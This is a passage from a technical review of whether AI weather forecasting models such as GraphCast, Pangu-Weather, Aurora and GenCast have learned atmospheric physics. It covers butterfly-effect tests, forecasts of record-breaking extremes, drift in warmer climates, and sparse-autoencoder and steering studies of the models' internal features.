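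Geostrophic balance in a network's output is weak evidence that it has learned physics. The balance is linear, so the average of two balanced maps is also balanced, and a network that merely averaged old weather maps would pass. Disturbing the balance and observing the recovery provides stronger evidence. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) sets up a test of this kind for four newer models, inserting observations directly and checking whether the response preserves the links between temperature, pressure and wind.

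Tropical cyclones are a harder case, because their winds curve so tightly that the balance is no longer linear. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, examined forecasts of the 2025 season's cyclones by GenCast and FGN, two Google DeepMind models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. Both models made the storms too weak, but storms with stronger winds still had lower pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.84 for GenCast and −0.83 for FGN, against −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. FGN's result is more interesting, because its training score is computed separately for each variable at each location, so it never directly rewards a match between wind and pressure.

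However, a rank correlation can't show that the relation between wind and pressure has the right form. Near the core of a strong cyclone, the pressure drop is roughly proportional to the square of the wind speed, so a storm with half the wind should have a quarter of the pressure drop. A network that halved both the wind and the pressure drop would break this rule but get the same rank correlation. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that the wind is right for a given pressure, or that the models have learned a mechanism.

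Sahu, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Does AI Learn Physics?*, found a similar mixture in GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet. The forecast cyclone tracks were off by less than 200 km on average four days ahead, and the storms had the warm core and low-level inflow of real cyclones, but their winds were always too weak. Sahu and colleagues trace this partly to the training data, ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds, so some of the error comes from the networks correctly learning inaccurate data.

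### The butterfly effect

AI models respond much less realistically to tiny disturbances than to large ones. In physics-based models, a tiny disturbance grows very fast inside storm clouds, spreads to larger scales, and changes the weather everywhere within about two weeks. This is called the *butterfly effect*. To test whether AI models reproduce it, Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran six of them from five versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere. For comparison, they also ran the physics-based model ICON on grids from 2.5 to 80 km.

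In the highest-resolution ICON run, the spread among the five forecasts, measured as the energy of the differences in wind, grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the AI models reproduced this growth.

| Runs | Growth in the first 12 hours | Where the differences grew | Apparent limit of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON | Very fast | In areas of rain | 12–13 days |
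| Pangu-Weather and Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | Slow | Where ordinary forecast errors grow | None |
| GraphCast and NeuralGCM on a GPU | Fast | Everywhere, as noise | About 15 and 17 days |
| FourCastNet and GenCast on a GPU | Slightly raised | Everywhere, as noise | Unclear |

The last column follows from the growth rates. If differences grow at a constant rate $\lambda$ from an initial size $\varepsilon$, they reach a size $D$ that ruins the forecast after

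$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{D}{\varepsilon}.$$

This time has no upper limit, because halving the initial error always adds the same amount, however small the error already is. In ICON, however, $\lambda$ rises once the errors are below about a tenth of today's, so each further halving adds less time.

The fast growth in the AI models depends on the processor, which shows that it isn't physical. It disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary CPU instead of a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs neural networks. GraphCast's differences shrank to about a fifth of their size. The likely cause is that these models calculate with fewer digits on a GPU, which makes the rounding errors larger than the disturbance under study.

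Selz and Craig attribute this response to the training data, mainly because the six models responded similarly despite wide differences in size and design. One of them, NeuralGCM, is partly a conventional solver. But all six learned from analyses or reanalyses, whose errors are about a thousand times as large as the disturbances in the test. Each training map is therefore consistent with many different real states. A network that minimises its average error learns the mean of what followed those states, and this mean hardly changes when the map changes by a thousandth of its error.

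Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, also attribute the missing butterfly effect to the data, but they argue that the data leave out small and fast motions. They used another set of equations by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but had no butterfly effect. In networks of the same design trained on all the variables at every time step, small disturbances grew rapidly, much as they do in the equations, but the forecasts were about seven times worse. These data contained no observational errors, so errors in the analyses can't be the whole explanation.

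Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps makes skilful forecasts for 9.3 days but has no butterfly effect. In the version with one-hour steps, small disturbances grow quickly, but its forecasts are skilful for only 2 days. This growth isn't clearly physical either, since it doesn't occur mainly where it rains.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it was skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. A physics-based model can't do this because friction and mixing smooth out small differences, and reversing those processes makes tiny errors grow rapidly. The network has evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, in which much of this loss of small differences doesn't occur.

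These results don't show that ordinary forecasts lack physics. The errors in real starting states are far larger than the disturbance from a butterfly, and from the second day onwards differences grew at about the same rate in the AI models as in ICON. But the results do limit what anyone can learn from these networks. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of Pangu-Weather couldn't show how a thundercloud disturbs the jet stream, because the network doesn't contain that process. The results also make GraphCast a doubtful guide to how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable, which matters for the 30-day runs by Vonich and Hakim.

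### Record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 when a land grid cell broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in ERA5. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi mostly matched or beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on weather in general, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap at each location. Zhang and colleagues see this as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

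Part of the pattern would appear even in an ideal forecast. Suppose a town's record is 35 °C, and the best available information points to 33 °C tomorrow, give or take 2 °C. A network trained to minimise squared error should forecast 33 °C. If the temperature then breaks the record by 1 degree, the forecast is 3 degrees too low, and if it breaks the record by 2 degrees, the forecast is 4 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though no better single forecast was possible.

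The lead author of the earlier study also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which counted misses and false alarms for records in 2022. These are the results for heat.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that didn't happen | Predicted records per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
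| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES does best when forecasts are scored only on days when a record was broken, which ignores false alarms. The AI models do better than HRES at longer lead times when the score heavily penalises false alarms. After Biegert and colleagues corrected for how readily each model predicts a record, all four models' forecasts contained roughly the same information, though Pangu-Weather's contained slightly less.

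This doesn't quite settle the dispute. Zhang and colleagues also compared days on which the forecast, rather than the observation, broke the record, and HRES still did better. Forecasting the mean also doesn't explain why HRES did better on the days when records fell. In the example, a single physics-based run with the same information would scatter around 33 °C, so its squared error on those days would be larger on average than that of a forecast of the mean. Predicting too many heat records helps HRES, but it predicted about the right number of cold and wind records. For those records, it may have a real advantage, or it may benefit from being scored against analyses that ECMWF makes with the same model.

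Comparing ensembles avoids some of these problems. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for the AI model FGN and 11–21% for GenCast, another AI model. The gap was narrower when forecasts were compared with weather station data, at 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble and 50–52% for the AI models. *Beyond the record* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI generally fails on events beyond historical extremes.

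The best AI models no longer miss more heat records than the physics-based system does, but miss rates are weak evidence of whether a model has learned physics. When Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction containing no physics to the physics-based ensemble, its miss rate fell to 9–16%, as low as FGN's. The ensemble's original misses must therefore have come largely from biases and too narrow a spread.

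A local record can also fall within the range of a global network's training data, because 40 °C is extreme in London but ordinary elsewhere. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as any event in the region's training data. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, which researchers attribute to similar events in other regions. This is a useful kind of interpolation, because the networks must have learned something about heavy rain that, like a physical relation, isn't tied to one place.

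A stricter test removes such events from the training data everywhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work by Sun and others, who retrained an AI weather model without the strongest tropical cyclones and found that it could not forecast storms of that strength. The network didn't extend what it had learned from weaker storms to stronger ones. This doesn't show that what it had learned about weaker storms was wrong, and the same limit applies to the convection network's failure in a climate 4 °C warmer.

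Learned models can sometimes go beyond their data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator whose designers withheld 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. It still produced storms beyond the boundary they had set, although they had instructed it to generate extreme ones. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona that would turn it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Running a different physics-based model from the same starting state would help to show whether the atmosphere could produce such a storm.

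### Forecasts from a colder and a warmer climate

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, ran AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. They took the starting conditions for 1955 from a reanalysis, those for 2023 from ECMWF's analyses, and those for 2049 from a physics-based simulation about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023. The models had been trained mainly on data from 1979 to 2017. Their ten-day temperature forecasts were skilful in all three climates, and the errors in 2049 were about as large as in 2023.

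The forecasts also drifted, with AIFS and GraphCast warming by 0.3 °C over ten days when started from 1955 conditions. When started from 2049 conditions, AIFS cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C. Pangu-Weather cools by 0.03 °C a day even in today's climate, so the warmer climate added about 0.04 °C a day of cooling in both models. Over ten days, this extra cooling adds up to 0.4 °C, more than a quarter of the way back to the 2023 temperature. GraphCast's global average stayed level because its cooling over land offset its warming over the tropical oceans.

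Over land, the map of the drift closely resembled the map of the difference between the two climates. This suggests that the networks rely on a correlation with each place's usual temperature that holds only while the climate stays the same. In today's climate, a place that is 2 °C warmer than usual tends to cool over the following days, so forecasting some cooling reduces a network's error. In 2049 the extra warmth is normal and the cooling doesn't follow. Missing inputs also explain some of the drift. All three models, which receive no data on sea ice, cooled the air over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice.

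A drift of 0.04 °C a day hardly matters in a weather forecast, but in a climate projection it would erase the warming within weeks. The models tested were 2024 versions, and newer ones may drift less.

The drift can be much faster in simulations of how warming changes a particular storm. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) compared the atmospheric river that hit California's Oroville Dam in 2017 with the same event in a warmer climate, using the physics-based model MPAS-A as the reference. The neural network SFNO lost almost the entire effect of the warming within 24 hours. Yet for Cyclone Xynthia, gradients from the same kind of network broadly matched those from the adjoint of a physics-based model. Sensitivities that look physical for a storm in today's climate therefore don't guarantee that the network can preserve the effect of a warmer one.

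## Physical features found inside AI weather models

Experiments that change the input weather show how a network responds, but not what happens inside it. Other researchers look for physical quantities in the network's internal activity. Their results can support three claims, each stronger than the last. A network *encodes* a quantity if researchers can read its value from the internal activity. It *uses* the quantity if the forecast depends on that part of the activity. It *computes with the quantity as nature does* if changing the quantity's value in the internal activity affects the forecast the way the same change would affect the atmosphere.

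To illustrate the difference, suppose that each of the three rain networks copies moisture $M$ and temperature $T$ into a hidden layer and computes the rain from that layer. $M$ and $T$ are always equal in the training data.

| Network | Can a researcher read $M$ from the hidden layer? | Extra rain after adding 1 to $M$ there | Strongest true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2T$ | Yes | 0 | It encodes $M$ |
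| $M+T$ | Yes | 1 | It uses $M$ |
| $2M$ | Yes | 2, as in nature | It computes with $M$ as nature does |

We can distinguish the networks by changing $M$, but not by reading the hidden layer. Even the claim that the layer contains $M$ can be wrong, because a layer that held only $T$ would seem to contain $M$ on every training day.

### Sparse autoencoders

GraphCast converts the weather into 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe, then updates them in 16 layers. A single one of these numbers often responds to several unrelated kinds of weather. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, therefore looked for meaningful combinations of them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network. If $v$ is the list of 512 numbers at one mesh point after layer 8, the autoencoder computes

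$$\alpha = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha + b.$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset and $\alpha$ holds the strengths of 4,096 *features*. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a direction, a fixed list of 512 numbers stored as a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, so the autoencoder rebuilds the state of each point as a weighted sum of 32 directions. Training adjusts the matrices until $\hat v$ is close to $v$, without any labels for kinds of weather. The dictionary can have far more than 512 entries because each point uses only a few at a time. For example, a hurricane feature can stay at zero over the Sahara.

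MacMillan and Ouellette trained the autoencoder on GraphCast's activity for 40 years of ERA5 weather and mapped where each feature was active. Some features followed the time of day or the season, and others followed the tropical rain belt, hot deserts or rainforests. To find storms, they compared the features with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. They scored the overlap by

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A\cap C|}{|A|+|C|},$$

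where $A$ is the set of mesh points at which a detector based on one feature reports a cyclone, and $C$ is the set of points that really lie in one. The best feature scored 0.48. If the detector and the storms each covered 100 points, they would share 48 of them. That is a high score for something so rare. Cyclones cover about one point in 10,000, so a detector that reported them everywhere would score 0.0002. The best of the 512 original numbers scored only 0.01.

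Two other features followed the seasonal spread of sea ice in the Arctic and Antarctic, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from the weather, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. GraphCast also receives the date and each point's location, which are enough to predict where the ice usually is. The forecasts from a warmer climate support this simpler explanation, since GraphCast cooled the air over the Weddell Sea where the simulation had lost its ice. A feature that tracked the real ice should shrink in a year such as 2012, when Arctic ice reached a record low.

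Some patterns would appear in any network that receives weather data. To identify them, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and seasonal cycles, so those cycles are not evidence of learning. Judged by eye, the trained network's most active features looked much more like weather than the random network's, which mostly marked fixed regions. Scoring the random network's features against the cyclone maps would show how much of the 0.48 comes from training.

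Other studies have used less demanding tests of encoding. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained linear classifiers to recognise coastlines, extreme temperatures and atmospheric instability from Aurora's internal activity, and found that Aurora captured the rarest events less well. Aurora receives a map of land and sea as an input, so the coastline result shows only that it retains this information. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, found a direction in GraphCast that follows humidity, which is also an input.

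*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) reports that the seasons dominate Aurora's internal activity and that extreme storms don't form a separate cluster. But the analysis pooled the activity over space before looking for clusters, which would dilute the signal of a storm that covers a tiny part of the globe, so Aurora could still have a cyclone feature as clear as GraphCast's.

### Five autoencoders for the same network

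*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) examines how much such findings depend on the autoencoder. Liu, Li and colleagues trained five autoencoders on layer 8 of the same GraphCast model, changing only the random seed, and compared the features with 205 cyclones at 2,115 time steps in 2018 and 2019. In the first autoencoder, the best feature had a median $F_1$ of 0.512 and the second-best had 0.203. Across all five, the best feature's median $F_1$ ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best ranged from 0.027 to 0.308.

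One autoencoder therefore shows a single clear cyclone feature while another shows two nearly equal candidates, and neither is necessarily wrong. Suppose one autoencoder has a perfect cyclone feature, with an $F_1$ of 1, and another has separate features for Atlantic and Pacific storms. If each of those two marks half of the cyclone points and nothing else, each scores $2 \times 0.5/(0.5+1) \approx 0.67$.

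Here the network is fixed, so the disagreement comes from the explanation, whereas in the tests with artificial oceans it came mainly from differences between the retrained networks. The claim that GraphCast has a cyclone feature therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, and results that recur in all five autoencoders are more reliable. Liu and colleagues found that several features relate to a cyclone's position in every autoencoder, and that a smaller group also follows the shape of its pressure field. They also cite evidence that features that change with the seed can still span the same set of directions.

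The choice of autoencoder also affects the results of interventions. Someone who altered only the Atlantic feature would see Pacific storms unchanged and might conclude that GraphCast makes little use of cyclone information. Altering the whole group of related features, and repeating this with each autoencoder, would avoid that mistake, but it would not show whether a second GraphCast trained from scratch had learned the same thing.

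Liu and colleagues also followed the best position feature through the 16 layers. Up to layer 7, it matched the storm's present position at least as well as its position six hours later. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later position better, and the same shift occurred for the pressure pattern from layer 9. Some shift of this kind was necessary because GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead. The shift is also small, since a cyclone moving at 5 metres per second travels about 110 km in six hours, which is roughly the distance between mesh points. Liu and colleagues describe all these results as evidence of "correspondence rather than use".

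For atmospheric rivers, the autoencoder adds less. MacMillan and Ouellette found a feature that was active along a river of moist air heading for the US west coast, and it followed the transport of water vapour more closely than the amount. But one of GraphCast's original 512 numbers scored 0.30 as a detector of atmospheric rivers, close to the best features. Liu and colleagues cite work by Mathai and others in which atmospheric-river features track the river's intensity and persist through the layers. No feature corresponded well to *blocking*, in which a stationary weather pattern holds up the westerly flow; the best score was 0.1.

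### Altering a feature

A feature can match every cyclone and still have no effect on the forecast, just as the output of the network $2T$ does not depend on the moisture in its hidden layer. An attention map that resembles a hurricane is weak evidence for the same reason. Altering the feature provides stronger evidence because the input and the weights stay the same, so any change in the forecast must come from the alteration.

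MacMillan and Ouellette did this for Hurricane Ida in 2021. At every step of a ten-day forecast, they changed the activity after layer 8 to

$$v' = v + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,w_f,$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the strength of the cyclone feature, $w_f$ is its direction and $\gamma$ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The rest of $v$, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, stayed as it was. Strengthening the feature gave Ida stronger winds and lower pressure, and weakening it did the opposite. The storm kept to roughly the same path and still died out over land, except that at $\gamma = 0.5$ it intensified without limit.

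They then compared the wind around the eye with the pressure. In a cyclone, the two should satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{u^2}{r} + f u,$$

where $Z$ is the height of a pressure surface, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $u$ is the wind around it and $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. For moderate alterations, the forecasts kept to this relation, which is a stricter check than the rank correlation between wind and pressure in the GenCast and FGN forecasts.

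However, the balance may not come from the feature, because the eight layers that follow may correct an unbalanced disturbance. MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility themselves, and Pangu-Weather did something similar when Hakim and Masanam gave it a low-pressure system without wind.

*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) tested two features associated with ingredients of a cyclone, convection and low-level vorticity. In seven rapidly strengthening storms, Gu and Last reduced each feature to its usual level on storm-free days. This reduced the forecast deepening of the storms by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. Altering control features that were active as often worldwide as the tested features reduced it by less than 0.1 hPa.

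The forecasts evidently use these two features, but the contrast with the controls is weaker evidence than it appears. Inside the storms, the control features were active at only about 2% of the level of the convection features, so removing them was a much smaller change. Random changes of equal size are a fairer control, but Gu and Last ran these only for the convection features and left them out of their main comparison.

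They also found that a network can depend on a feature with no physical meaning. When they rotated the input weather around the globe, six features stayed at the same mesh points instead of moving with it. Setting one of these to zero raised the two-day forecast error for the height of the 500 hPa surface by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature of similar extent that was active over land made almost no difference. Since the mesh feature hardly responds to the weather, later layers may use it as a constant. Holding it at its average, instead of at zero, would show whether its variations matter.

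GraphCast usually underestimates rapid strengthening, so Gu and Last tried to correct this by amplifying the features. When they chose the best amplification for each storm in hindsight, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity. The table shows the results of choosing each storm's amplification using the other six storms.

| Forecast | Median error in central pressure |
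|---|---|
| GraphCast, unaltered | 6.4 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 hPa |
| Unaltered forecast plus the average correction from the other six storms | 2.3 hPa |

Multiplying the convection feature's excess by 2.5 cut Ida's error by 71% but more than quadrupled the error for Typhoon Haiyan. The method in the last row doesn't change the network or use any physics, yet it has the lowest median error. So an improved forecast is poor evidence that a feature plays the role of the process it is named after. The target was also wrong, because storms in ERA5 like these are more than 40 hPa too weak.

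Amplifying the vorticity features in forecasts of Hurricane Ida also raised the cyclone feature that MacMillan and Ouellette had found, by up to 65%. The network could be computing the cyclone feature partly from the vorticity features. The increase could also arise because each altered forecast becomes the next input, and a stronger storm in the input would raise the cyclone feature anyway. Measuring the effect within a single forecast step, in a layer after the altered one, would distinguish these explanations.

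### Steering close to the output

*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to a network's activity. How much it reveals depends partly on how much of the network processes the change afterward. A change made just before the output may do little more than add the desired pattern to the output map.

*Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) steered a small weather model called SONNY by shifting its activity along a chosen direction after the last full-width transformer block. The direction came from KAN-SAE, an autoencoder that learns a separate response curve for each feature. This lets a feature stay near zero until conditions pass a threshold, which may suit phenomena such as heatwaves. KAN-SAE used 975 of its 1,024 features, compared with 566 for an ordinary autoencoder, but it reproduced slightly less of the variance in SONNY's activity (84.2% against 86.6%). Despite the paper's title,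 KAN-SAE is nonlinear only in how it calculates the features, and it still rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum of directions.

One feature was most active over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a heatwave. Steering the model by adding this feature's direction raised the average forecast temperature over Europe by up to 1.42 °C, with almost no effect elsewhere, and the warming increased almost linearly with the amount added. Cheon takes this as evidence that the feature encodes the intensity of a heatwave, but we would also expect a linear response if the output stage simply converts this direction into warmth. The abstract describes a typhoon feature as confirmed by steering, but the experiments steer only the heatwave feature. The evidence for the proposed "circuit" that activates the heatwave feature is its correlation with two features in the first layer, which Cheon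 did not alter.

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, worked with Walrus, a transformer trained on simulations of many physical systems. They needed no autoencoder. They averaged Walrus's activity over simulations with vortices, subtracted the average over simulations of smooth flow, and used the difference as the direction:

$$\Delta = \bar a_{\text{vortices}} - \bar a_{\text{smooth}}.$$

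Subtracting the vortex direction $\Delta$ removed vortices from a fluid, and adding it produced them in smooth flow. Directions for diffusion and simulation speed worked the same way. The vortex direction also had related effects in systems it did not come from. It increased rotation along shock fronts in a gas, and it turned drifting spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction where nothing flows.

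Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned an abstract representation of rotation. The transfer is good evidence that the same direction works across several systems, but the chemical result is evidence against interpreting it as the physics of a vortex. Spirals in the chemical system come from reaction and diffusion, not from the forces that turn a fluid, so a direction that produces both chemical spirals and fluid vortices may represent their shape rather than the physics behind them.

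The pressure field gives another reason for doubt. Weakening a vortex should flatten pressure differences, but subtracting $\Delta$ swapped the highs and lows. That $\Delta$ had separate values for every location, so using it was close to adding or subtracting an average picture of vortices. When Fear and colleagues averaged $\Delta$ over all locations, the highs and lows no longer swapped. However, the vortices created by the averaged $\Delta$ were smaller and less well formed, even when it was applied more than three times as strongly.

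They steered at the last block before the output stage, and they leave open whether Walrus simulates a vortex or only makes the output look like one. One test would be to steer for a single step, then run the resulting state without further steering in both Walrus and an ordinary fluid solver. If the vortex has consistent velocity and pressure, it should develop in much the same way in both.

### Whether the network computes as the atmosphere does

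Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, ask whether these models solve physical equations of their own, different from the ones in conventional models. They propose to treat the list of numbers at each mesh point as the position of a particle in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Each layer moves the particles, and the movement runs downhill on a learned "free energy". In its simplest form,

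$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\nabla E(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ contains the positions of all the particles after layer $i$, $E$ is the energy and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. GraphCast does compute each layer as $x_{i+1} = x_i + F_i(x_i)$, but so do many networks that have nothing to do with weather. The new part of the hypothesis is that the updates $F_i$ follow the slope of an energy.

Craig and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. First, different models forecast well and badly on similar occasions, and their internal activity is similar. Craig's workshop slides, also titled *The physics of AI weather models*, report an alignment between Aurora and GraphCast of about 0.5 in the winter mid-latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics. Second, GraphCast and Aurora change large weather patterns in their early layers and smaller ones in later layers, which fits a descent towards a minimum.

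Neither observation requires an energy to explain it. Some weather is hard for any model to predict, and networks trained on the same reanalysis have to retain much of the same information. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, by the same research group, attributes the order of scales to the fact that most of the atmosphere's variance is in large patterns. If large patterns contribute 100 units of squared error and small ones contribute 1, halving the large errors removes 75 units and halving the small ones removes 0.75. Any network that improves its forecast in stages would therefore benefit from correcting the large patterns first.

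A stricter test is available. If an update follows the slope of an energy, its derivatives must be symmetric:

$$\frac{\partial F_a}{\partial x_b} = \frac{\partial F_b}{\partial x_a}.$$

Nudging number $b$ must change the update of number $a$ exactly as much as nudging $a$ changes the update of $b$. An arbitrary network does not have this symmetry, and researchers could test for it with backpropagation. The condition assumes ordinary distances in the space of particles, and a learned measure of distance would loosen it. The current evidence is compatible with the hypothesis but gives little reason to prefer it. In the slides, Craig calls the conclusions "tentative" and lists the form of the energy as an open question.

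To trace how GraphCast reaches its forecast, the decoding study also converted the activity after each layer into a weather map, using a linear conversion fitted for that layer followed by GraphCast's own output stage. Skipping all 16 layers still gave a usable forecast. For most variables, its squared error was 30–70% of that of assuming the weather stays the same. In this forecast, large atmospheric waves had already moved downstream, although the mesh points had not exchanged any information.

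GraphCast can do this because it receives the weather at two successive times, along with the date and location, and can extend the recent trend. A physics-based model instead calculates the movement from the forces between neighbouring cells. Part of GraphCast's forecast is therefore realistic without being calculated from those forces. The intermediate maps are harder to interpret as stages of a calculation. The conversions were fitted to reproduce the final layer, so they would tend to give a blurred six-hour forecast even if a middle layer represented the weather three hours ahead. Fitting them to the weather at three hours as well would help to distinguish these cases.

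A network could take such a route and still respond to each physical quantity as the atmosphere does. For the convection feature, researchers could measure how much extra rain an altered forecast contains. Each extra millimetre of rain releases about 2.5 million joules of heat per square metre as the vapour condenses. Adding that heat to the same storm in a physics-based model would show how much and how quickly the storm should deepen. None of these studies compares the network's response with a physics-based model's in this way, so the evidence currently shows only that weather models use these features.
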